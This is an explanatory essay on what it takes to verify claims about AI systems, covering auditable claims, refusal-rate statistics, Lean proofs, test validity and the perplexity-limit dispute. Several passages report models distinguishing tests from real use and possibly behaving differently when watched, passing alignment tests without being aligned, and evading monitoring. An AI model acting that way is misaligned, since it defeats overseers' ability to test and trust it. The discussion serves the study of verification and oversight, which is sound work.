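# What counts as verifying a claim about an AI system

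## What does it mean to verify a claim about an AI system?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about their systems, such as that a model passed a safety test or that a human approves every action an automated agent takes. Customers, insurers and governments act on these claims, but few of them can inspect the company themselves. Verifying a claim means establishing whether it is true, using evidence that a sceptic could accept.

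A *model* is the trained program that turns a request into an answer. A *system* or *service* is the model together with everything around it, such as standing instructions, filters and the page where users type. A *claim* is a statement about an AI system, or about how people build or run it, that is either true or false. The *claimant* makes the claim and is usually the system's developer or operator. The *verifier* checks the claim and does not simply take the claimant's word for it. Verifying a company's claims about a chatbot is different from fact-checking the chatbot's answers.

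By 2020 many AI developers had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anybody followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that developers should make claims that other people can check. They noted that air passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions surrounding aviation, not because of the company's PR campaigns. They also feared a race, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to be less careful itself.

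### One claim, four parts

Suppose a company publishes this sentence: "The model behind our public service refuses requests for help with cyberattacks at least 99% of the time." The company is imaginary, but sentences much like it turn up in system cards, the reports that leading AI companies publish about a new model. It reads as a single fact. For a customer to rely on it, though, four things have to be true:

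1. The model that the company tested is the model that the public service runs.
2. The company ran the test as it described it, and the test gave the stated figure.
3. The result also holds for requests that the test did not contain.
4. Nobody is using a version of the model that lacks the safeguard.

Strictly, the sentence is only about the public service, so it would still be true if a few special customers had an unguarded version. But a reader who worries about cyberattacks will take it to mean that no customer has one, and the company probably knows that.

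An honestly reported test result can go out of date. If a company tests a model in March and adjusts it in April, the March figure describes a model that nobody uses anymore. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change their habits.

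Engineers may have run a test with a stricter filter than customers get, or left out a bad batch of results. Brundage and colleagues complain that published information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld its worst findings. Published information also does not usually show whether the result generalises. A model that refuses 990 of 1,000 blunt requests in English may well help a person who asks in Welsh, or who spreads the attack over a dozen innocent-looking questions. Developers may also keep a dangerous system for internal use, or give selected customers one with fewer guardrails, and testing the public product will not reveal either.

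One check cannot answer all of these questions, because they differ in kind. Anyone who holds two models can easily check whether they are identical by comparing the files, but outsiders normally hold neither. The question of how a test went is about the past, while the question of what the model will do with next week's requests calls for a forecast. The claim that no unguarded version exists is about an absence, which a verifier cannot observe directly.

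### Who says "verification", and what they mean

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues deliberately set a fairly low bar for verifiability. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. Certainty comes in degrees, and they did not expect most claims about AI development to be established with absolute certainty. The claim that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests meets their definition because we can describe evidence that would refute it, such as the model answering three hundred of ten thousand new requests. A claim needs more than this before anyone can check it.

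The 2026 proposal, by a largely different group under the same first author, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a figure for the computing power used to train a model. They define evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that operates it. Assessment is their umbrella term for both, and an audit is a particularly systematic kind of assessment.

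Evaluating a system and verifying a claim about it are easy to confuse because the work can look the same. A university group that sends 1,000 hacking requests to the service, counts 970 refusals and publishes the number has evaluated the system. If the group sends the same requests to find out whether the company's claimed 99% refusal rate is true, it is trying to verify a claim. It then also has to consider details it could otherwise ignore, such as whether the company counted a half-answer as a refusal.

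Industrial standards distinguish verification from validation more exactly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), a standard for bodies that check other people's claims, defines verification as confirming a claim through objective evidence that it meets specified requirements. Validation uses the requirements of "a specific intended future use" instead. Both definitions adapt the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the general vocabulary of quality management, which ISO (2026) has since replaced. That edition contrasted specified requirements with the requirements of an intended use. The 2019 standard added the word "future", which made the contrast one of time. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, while validation can confirm only that a claim about the future is plausible.

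In the running example, the claim "In our last test the model refused 992 of 1,000 requests" is a candidate for verification. The claim "The model refuses at least 99% of the time" also covers future requests, for which ISO/IEC would offer only validation. The company could instead make a claim about a closed period, such as the service's actual traffic in October. That claim could be checked, but it would be less useful to a customer deciding in December whether to buy.

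Under the standard, a verification body may be a department of the organisation that makes the claim, so the word "verified" does not by itself mean that an outsider checked it. The resulting statement reflects the situation only at the moment when the body issues it. A companion guideline, also titled *Conformity assessment*, explains that such statements are normally one-off and have no period of validity. Certification, by contrast, applies for a defined period. Verification is already used for claims such as a firm's greenhouse gas emissions, and ISO/IEC named artificial intelligence as a possible new application.

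In arms control, verification checks whether a promise is being kept. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), by a panel of government experts, describes it as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from a UN research institute and a London research centre, gives nearly the same definition and distinguishes verification from monitoring and transparency. Monitoring is how the verifier obtains information, whether by seismic sensors or human inspectors. Transparency is openness with information, and verification is the judgement the parties reach from all the information they have.

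This tradition suits claims such as "we are training no model above a certain size", which closely resemble treaty obligations. But besides finding the truth, a verification system is meant to deter cheating and build confidence. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that it can deter without being fully effective, since a cheat can never be sure of going unnoticed. So a treaty's verification system may be doing its job even in a year when it could not establish whether a particular state complied. The handbook also warns that a violator may go through inspections in order to be declared compliant. The UN panel conceded that violations involving dual-use goods may escape detection or be impossible to confirm as illicit.

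Diplomats have also had to ask which sceptic the evidence must convince. The UN's principles of verification, reproduced in slides from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), call for timely, "clear and convincing evidence" of compliance or non-compliance. UNIDIR writes in another paper that one can usually describe what a verification system can technically do, but that its adequacy is "in the eye of the beholder", and each state judges it according to its own situation. The same seems true of AI. The same evidence for the 99% figure may be enough for a shopper but not for a rival government.

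Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) use "verification" most broadly in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, to mean a whole regime for governing deployment. It includes formal checks, expert validation, institutional review, monitoring after release, a way for affected people to contest decisions, and the power to withdraw permission. They argue that hospitals and courts need not wait to use AI until researchers can explain its inner workings, because societies already license surgeons without a theory of the surgeon's mind, relying on examinations, monitoring, liability and the threat of being struck off. They add that a model's ability is uneven even across similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. They therefore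 argue that permission should be granted for a particular use, not for a model in general.

Konrad and colleagues turn this into a score. For a deployment *d* they ask six yes-or-no questions: whether it has a defined domain, checkable outputs, monitoring, a named responsible party, a route of appeal and a procedure for revocation. Each answer *v* is 1 or 0, and the score is the smallest of them:

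VC(*d*) = min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆)

A single zero is enough to withhold authorisation, however good the other answers are.

This list is sensible for a regulator, but it does not tell a reader whether the 99% claim is true. The six answers record whether checks, monitors and appeal routes exist, so a company could score 1 with a model that refuses only 90% of hacking requests, at least until its monitoring detected the problem. Another company could prove its 99% claim and score 0 because it had no appeals procedure. Konrad and colleagues could fairly reply that a true figure was never sufficient reason to deploy a system. That is right, but it is an argument for having both good governance and true claims, and if "verified" comes to mean "well governed", we lose the short word for "shown to be true". For claims, it is worth keeping the narrower meaning, in which verifying a specific statement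 requires evidence that settles whether it is true.

### A proof whose author nobody has to trust

Formal verification, the strictest sense of verification, means proving mathematically that a technical claim is true. The claim is then certain if the proof's assumptions hold. In 2026, AI systems wrote impressive proofs of this kind.

Many of these proofs use Lean, a proof assistant. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, which is exact enough for a computer to check. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe a small trusted core, the kernel, which checks proofs so nobody has to take them on trust. The slides *Lean* by Leonardo de Moura, who created the program, give a simple example. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. Suppose someone claims that 3 is odd and offers *k* = 2 as the proof. Lean rejects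 it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, but it would accept *k* = 1. The result doesn't depend on who offered the proof. A reader has to trust only the kernel, and several independent kernels exist for anyone who wants to check a proof with more than one.

The same procedure works on proofs a hundred pages long. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented AI-generated results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and OpenAI released a Lean certificate for each. As Taylor (2026) observed in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, anyone can download such proofs and check them in minutes.

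On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof passed Lean, and Quanta Magazine reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result even while they argued about everything else. Lean's check does not depend on where a proof came from, which matters here because almost everything about this proof's origin invites suspicion. OpenAI had not released the model that found it, and some 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem at a cost that executives put in the millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also reported a quarrel over credit with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic.

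OpenAI's account of the discovery also included claims about the AI system and how people ran it. According to a passage that the software writer Simon Willison quotes, the agents needed about 88 hours and used roughly 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text in which a model writes. Axios reports that the company told reporters the effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two other famous problems. Even a hostile outsider can check the theorem with the Lean file, but outsiders can't check this history because the file doesn't record it. The dispute over credit depends partly on claims like these, and the public has only the two parties' conflicting accounts of them.

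Accepting the theorem also requires assumptions. For one thing, until the Lean file is public, readers have to take the company's word that Lean accepted the proof. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI first described the Navier–Stokes result on a press call, before publishing the proof, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had put out preprints on related problems with Lean files that anyone could run.

A machine-checked proof also depends on the software that checks it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presents a bogus short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, and for this one it listed three standard axioms and an extra one that requires the reader to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. A careful reader checks this list before accepting a proof. Trail of Bits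 also want more alternative kernels, so that a flaw in one prover is not enough to get a false proof accepted.

The last assumption is that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Somebody has to translate the theorem from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and a mistake in translation can produce a valid certificate for the wrong theorem, according to the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Someone who knows only the headline "Navier–Stokes can blow up" would have to read the formal statement to learn that OpenAI's theorem is about a fluid under a smooth outside force.

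Even so, these lists of things to trust are short, and a determined reader can work through them. The 99% claim is much harder to verify. A Lean file contains all the evidence, whereas a test report describes events on somebody else's computers. A test also covers only the requests it contained, unlike a proof about all odd numbers, which covers every one of them. "Request for help with a cyberattack" has no definition that a kernel could apply. OpenAI can publish a proof without losing anything, but a company that published its model would be giving away the product it sells, and publishing some details of its safeguards would help the people they are meant to stop.

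Unlike a theorem, a model may also change its behaviour when somebody checks it. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. A model that can recognise a test could refuse a request there and comply with it in real use. Konrad and colleagues therefore class test suites as empirical checks, which yield probabilities, and reserve the word "decisive" for formal checks inside a formal system. People disagree about how far formal proof could ever establish the safety of AI systems. Taylor, who now runs an AI company and earlier helped to set up the US government's work on AI safety, thinks that verification already works in mathematics but lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence.

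### Four activities and one result

Companies have no proof to give when someone asks them to support a claim, so they offer other things, most of which fall into four categories.

Disclosure is the claimant's publication of information about the system, usually in a system card. Logging means that software records events while the system runs, such as each request and what the model did with it. A risk control is a measure inside the developer's organisation that is meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a release gate, which is a rule that no model goes out until certain people have approved it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines claims, records and practices, then states a conclusion. How much confidence that conclusion deserves may depend on what the auditor had to take on trust.

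For someone who doubts a claim, verification is a result that a company's activities may or may not achieve, even if the company carries them out, pays for them and advertises them. Brundage and colleagues call verification an activity, as nearly everyone does in everyday speech, but this usage makes it easy to hear "we carried out verification" as "the claim turned out to be true". Arms controllers more helpfully separate inspecting a site from judging whether a state has complied. Inspectors can spend a month at a site with every camera working and still be unable to make that judgement.

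The company with the 99% claim could have the same problem. It could publish a 200-page system card, log every refusal, run a good filter and hire an auditor who reads all its safety policies and finds them in order. But if nobody compared the tested model with the one the public uses, a customer would still not know whether the figure applies to the product on sale.

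## What must a claim and its evidence be like before the claim can be verified?

People need to agree on what a claim's words mean before they test it. Suppose that a laboratory asks the company's public service how to break into a bank's network and gets half of the instructions. The company counts this as a refusal because the model withheld the dangerous half, but the laboratory counts it as help. Neither is lying, and both have seen the same answer. More testing will not settle the disagreement, because it is about what "refuses" means.

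### What a checkable claim contains

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what the parties need to settle. They write about AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sending email, but their scheme fits other systems too. They call a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things:

1. the policy that it refers to, and which version
2. the actions and the period that it covers
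3. the records needed to check it, which a verifier must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The parties fix all four before anyone reaches a verdict, and there are three possible verdicts. For example, a claim that every action of some kind complied with a policy is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one action within the claim's scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

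Under this scheme, even a well-specified claim can go undecided. If a storage failure destroys the records that the claim depends on, the auditor reports the claim as undecidable and the loss as a separate fault. The auditor does not treat the missing records as a sign that nothing went wrong, as claimants tend to, or as a sign of a cover-up, as critics tend to.

The scheme comes from ISAE 3000, an international accountancy standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts. Before accepting a job under it, a practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao and colleagues use the policy as the criteria and the records as the evidence. They leave out things a professional would have to add, such as sampling and the auditor's independence. They have not tested the method, and their one worked case, about a firm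 whose agent sends emails, uses invented records.

"Our agent is safe" fails the definition because the claim includes no policy defining what a safe agent must never do and no dates for when it was safe. Without these, no evidence can settle it. If the agent deletes a customer's files, the company can answer that nobody was hurt, or that it has since replaced that version. A critic can dismiss a thousand good test results by saying that safety means more than that.

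The 99% claim looks much better because it contains a number, but it also falls short. It names no model version and no period, and it leaves "request for help with a cyberattack" undefined. It doesn't mention any records. Here is one way to repair it:

| Element | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 3 of the company's policy on cyber misuse, which lists the kinds of request that count as asking for help with an attack. An answer with any usable step in it counts as help, even if the rest is a refusal. |
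| Actions and period | Answers that the public service, running model version 4.2, gives between 1 and 31 October to requests from a pool of 200,000 that the company has not seen. |
| Records and writers | An outside laboratory records every request it sends and every answer it gets. Two graders whom the company does not employ record whether each answer is a refusal. The company's release log gives the model version. |
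| Decision rule | The laboratory draws 10,000 requests at random and sends each of them once. With 9,917 or more refusals the claim is supported, with 9,882 or fewer it is contradicted, and with any number in between it is undecidable. |

The third row lists writers because how far anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The release log is the weak point here because the company writes it. The row also requires records of what the service did, since a settings file shows only what a system could do.

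The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it covers only one month, one version and one pool of requests. Zhao and colleagues narrowed their own example in the same way, from "a person approves every external email" to a statement about emails with attachments in March. Confirming the narrow claim does not confirm the broad one. But the narrow claim is less useful for marketing, so the company will be tempted to keep printing the broad one next to the word "verified".

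### How many refusals are enough?

The figures in the last row of the table may seem needlessly detailed, since it would be simpler to count the refusals and check whether they reach 99%.

Suppose that the laboratory had sent only 1,000 requests and counted 990 refusals. That is exactly 99%, but a sample can be lucky. A model whose true refusal rate is 98.5% would refuse at least 990 of 1,000 random requests in about 12% of such tests. Statisticians therefore calculate a lower bound, the smallest true rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a result this good. With the usual 95% confidence, it is the *p* for which

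P(at least 990 refusals in 1,000 requests, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.05

The solution is about 98.3%, so the test establishes only that the model's refusal rate is at least that high. This does not support the company's claim of at least 99%, but it does not refute it either, so the proper verdict is undecidable. The test would have supported the claim if the model had refused at least 996 of the 1,000.

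A larger test can establish more at the same refusal rate. If the model refuses 992 of 1,000 requests, the lower bound is about 98.6%. If it refuses 9,920 of 10,000, which is also 99.2%, the lower bound is just above 99%, high enough to verify the company's claim.

Under a strict rule, a company can make a true claim and still fail the test. A model that truly refuses 99.5% of requests satisfies a claim of "at least 99%", yet it would reach the required 996 refusals in only about 44% of tests with 1,000 requests. With 10,000 requests, it would pass almost every time. A model that refuses exactly 99% would nearly always fail, however large the test, because the rule is designed to pass such borderline models at most one time in twenty. A company that wants to establish "at least 99%" therefore needs a model that refuses somewhat more than 99% of requests, or it should claim less.

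People could reasonably choose a laxer rule, for instance if wrongly rejecting a good model would do more damage than accepting a slightly worse one. But they have to choose it before seeing the result, because a company that has just counted 990 refusals will favor the simple percentage. The rule also has to set the number of tests. If the company tests its 98.5% model five times and publishes only the best result, it has nearly an even chance of being able to report "99%".

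All these figures assume that the laboratory draws its requests independently and at random. If somebody wrote 50 requests and had a program reword each one 20 times, the test would have 1,000 requests, but a model that fails on one will probably fail on its rewordings too. The real uncertainty would then be much larger than the formula gives.

### A correct number can measure the wrong thing

Suppose the model refuses 9,999 of the 10,000 requests. The number is then certain, but people may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief based on their longer paper *Measurement to Meaning*, stress that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and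 poor evidence for another.

A claim about an AI system may concern a *criterion*, such as arithmetic accuracy, which we can measure directly, or a *construct*, such as intelligence, which is abstract and which we can only infer. High marks in a standardised maths test are decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator. A high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is much weaker evidence that the model is intelligent, because intelligence also involves common sense, adaptability and much else that the problems don't test.

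Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. Developers have cited high scores as proof of "graduate-level reasoning". Salaudeen and colleagues assess how well GPQA supports three claims. They find that it mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a model can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, for example from medicine or engineering and from questions without answer options. They find little support for the claim of general reasoning ability. They call their grading subjective, and another panel might grade the claims differently, but the support clearly weakens as the claim gets broader.

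The brief turns validity into five questions, and each of them can trip up the 99% figure:

- *Does the test cover all relevant cases?* The pool may contain only blunt requests.
- *Does it agree with an accepted standard?* Professional hackers hired to attack the model may get through far more often than the test suggests.
- *Does it measure the intended thing?* The model may be reacting to words like "hack" without recognising dangerous requests that avoid them.
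- *Does the result carry over to other settings?* It may not hold in other languages.
- *What happens when people act on the score?* A company that chases 99% may end up with a model that also turns away the engineers who defend networks.

A simple way to guard against the last possibility is to check how well a trivial method would do. A program that refuses every request, including harmless ones, would score 100% on this test. Zhao and colleagues recommend such comparisons and show why with their own benchmark, which scores methods for spotting AI agents that have more permissions than their task requires. The score runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. A set of rules based on published security guidance scores 0.654 overall, while flagging every agent scores 0.601. On two of the benchmark's six data sources, the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything. On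 another source, a method that looks only at the order in which the permissions are listed scores a perfect 1.000, so a high score there reflects how somebody put the data together.

Comparing companies raises the same problem. Researchers who attack models often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that applying the same procedure to two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, running the same 1,000 requests on two companies' models doesn't give a valid comparison if one company trained its model on those requests.

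### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity as a criterion for how capable an AI model is, perhaps the most contested construct in the field. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it always gives it one tenth, its perplexity is 10. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, which they also call the pretraining loss. For a text of *N* tokens it is

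loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

and a lower loss means better prediction. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report, lists the figures that OpenAI published, all measured on one fixed internal dataset. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and at about 0.76 models began to solve mathematical problems that had long been open.

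In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached an agreed milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

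"Our new model has a loss of 0.72 on this dataset" could become a very good auditable claim, because anyone with access to the model and the dataset could recompute the figure. But the public is worried about what the model can do, and its loss on a dataset may not reflect that.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. A Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against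 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat with almost no effort by changing the training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. Under a limit, a company would want its model to do badly on a test, which is easier to arrange than the good result companies normally want. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. If that is right, the limit could make the world less safe even if every company verifiably complied.

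The unit of measurement is another problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits it into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. A rule covering losses below 0.70 would then apply only to the second company. Dividing by the number of characters would remove the difference, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard, but the rule would have to specify it.

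The two sides of the dispute are fairly close. According to 杨, Pachocki had already conceded that companies use different datasets and that loss misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and wants to add measures of capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argues that perplexity may also be better than limiting computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

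Kaplan's extra measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure consistently. Two laboratories that compute a loss correctly will get the same number, but they are unlikely to agree on a model's "ability to evade monitoring". Whoever writes such a limit has to either give up some validity or make the limit harder for outsiders to check.

### Are the most important claims ready for this?

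*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is about loss-of-control risk, the danger that people lose the ability to direct or stop powerful AI systems. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature because what companies say about this risk is far too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

Her first reason is that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies do report results on tests of their models' alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without being aligned. Second, nobody can confidently say how large the risk could be even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly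 become much more powerful. Third, no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce evidence before they verify anything. They should investigate the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding inventive ways to test them. They should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the argument, and readers could tell a tough investigator from an overly friendly one. Cotra admits that such openness has limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

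Defenders of verification can answer that many useful claims are about conduct, and that these can be checked before there is a science of risk. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to make one such claim checkable. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. For that they need a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way and that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that exempts some safety work and outside use, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. An auditor could then investigate a claim such as "In October we spent no more than a fifth of our computing power on capabilities activities".

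Writing precise claims may also help produce the evidence Cotra wants. An auditor who returns "undecidable" has to name the missing record, so the company knows what to record next time. The perplexity proposal was specific enough for Kaplan to show, within two weeks, which pairs of models it would rank in the wrong order, whereas a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to test in this way.

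These answers only partly address the objection. Westover and Sheffield say that their definition does not perfectly measure what improves capabilities, so a company could stay within the limit and still run a large risk. Companies also choose which claims to make precise, and they will tend to choose the ones they can meet. Cotra seems right about sentences like "the risk of losing control of this model is very low", which nobody currently knows how to turn into an auditable claim. Her objection applies much less to the 99% claim. She also says that checking whether companies keep their commitments is valuable.

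### Evidence that would look the same either way

Even if a claim is precise and measures the right thing, the evidence may be unable to settle it. Zhao and colleagues give a short proof of this.

If a verifier would have exactly the same records whether a claim is true or false, any rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict in both cases. A rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" here, because either of the other verdicts would be wrong in one of the two cases.

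The company's test report, for example, would be identical whether the company tested the model its customers use or tested a more cautious model and then put a different one online. This means nobody can establish from the report alone that the public service refuses 99% of requests. The verifier needs a record that would differ between the two cases, such as answers from the public service itself.

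How much the lemma rules out depends on which worlds a reader considers possible. Zhao and colleagues assume that a company may leave things out of its records but never invents an action, and that independent record keepers are accurate. A reader who thinks the company does invent entries has to consider more worlds, so more claims become undecidable. A reader who suspects that the company, the laboratory and the graders are all colluding can't verify anything. Anyone who says that evidence would convince a sceptic therefore has to specify what the sceptic still trusts.

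In practice records are seldom exactly equally likely in both worlds, and a graded version of the lemma is more useful. It is Bayes' rule, written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the evidence does not change the reader's belief, as in the lemma. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks the 99% claim is as likely to be true as false, then reads in the system card that the company has strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Companies write such things whether or not they are true, so let the probability of reading it be 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The reader's belief rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Suppose instead that the model passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.95 if the claim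 is true and 0.05 if it is false. The reader's belief then rises from 50% to 95%.

Many weak pieces of evidence are a poor substitute for one with this kind of contrast. Ten statements as weak as the one in the system card would raise the belief to only about 63%, even if they were independent, which ten paragraphs from the same press office are not. One strong test would raise even a belief that started at 10% to about 68%, and a second independent test of equal strength would raise it to about 98%.

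But the absence of weak evidence can change a reader's belief more than its presence would. If nearly every company with good safeguards writes that sentence and this company does not, the reader's belief that its safeguards are good should fall from 50% to about 33%.

The formula also shows what happens when claimants can influence the evidence. Suppose the company runs the strong test five times, independently, and publishes only the best result. If the claim is true, the company will almost certainly have a pass to publish. If the claim is false, the chance of at least one pass rises from 5% to about 23%. A reader who knows about all five runs should be about 82% confident in the claim, while a reader who sees only the published result will still be 95% confident.

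### Refuting is cheaper than supporting

A single exception can refute a claim about every case. If a company says that its service refused every request for help with a cyberattack in October, one confirmed answer with working attack code refutes the claim, even if half of the other records are missing. To support the claim, the verifier needs all the October requests, or at least evidence that rules out an unrecorded failure.

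An exception counts against a claim only if it is real. A screenshot on social media may be doctored, or it may come from a different model or date. Exceptions are harder to establish when they depend on something not having happened. To show that nobody approved an action, a verifier needs the complete record of approvals, because any missing part could contain the approval.

A claim of "at least 99%" is still easier to refute than to support, but the asymmetry is milder because one exception cannot refute it. If users sent the service exactly 40,000 requests for help with cyberattacks in October, the claim that it refused at least 99% of them allows up to 400 failures. A verifier can refute the claim by confirming 401 failures, but supporting it without sampling requires confirming 39,600 refusals.

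Gaps in the records therefore do more damage than their size suggests. If a share *m* of the cases is missing and the service refused a share *r* of the rest, then all we know about the true rate is that

*r*(1 − *m*) ≤ true rate ≤ *r*(1 − *m*) + *m*

If 2% of the October records are missing and every request in the remaining 98% was refused, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 98% to 100%, so the claim cannot be decided from the records. If the company decides which records go missing, a sceptic will not accept the assumption that the missing cases resemble the others.

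Sampling at random from a complete list saves a verifier most of the labour of reading every case. If some records are missing, even ten thousand randomly drawn requests are evidence only about the records that survive. For some claims, such as the claim that nobody has an unguarded copy of the model, there is no list to sample from.

### Six conditions

The following six conditions are a synthesis. No single source lists them together, although Zhao and colleagues supply much of the material. A claim about an AI system counts as verified to the extent that the claim and its evidence meet all six:

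1. **The claim is specified.** It says what counts as success, for which version and period, which records matter and who writes them, and what result would lead to which verdict. The claimant and the verifier agree on this before they see the result.
2. **The evidence would differ if the claim were false.** A report that the company would have published in any case fails here.
3. **The claimant could not have shaped the evidence.** The company did not choose the requests, grade the answers or pick the best of several runs.
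4. **The evidence concerns the right system.** The model in the test is the model in the claim, with the same filters and instructions around it.
5. **The evidence covers the whole scope.** The verifier has every case, or a random sample from a complete list, and the cases represent what the claim is about.
6. **The evidence is still current.** Nobody has since changed the model, its surroundings or the way people use it so much that the result no longer applies.

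Conditions 3 to 6 are special cases of condition 2. If the company tested the wrong model, its report would look the same whether or not the right model refuses requests. The same is true if the report is out of date or leaves out the awkward cases. The conditions are listed separately because failing each one calls for a different remedy. Sending another 10,000 requests makes a lucky pass less likely, but it doesn't show which model answered them. An outside laboratory can stop the company from choosing the questions, but its results will still be out of date once the company updates the model.

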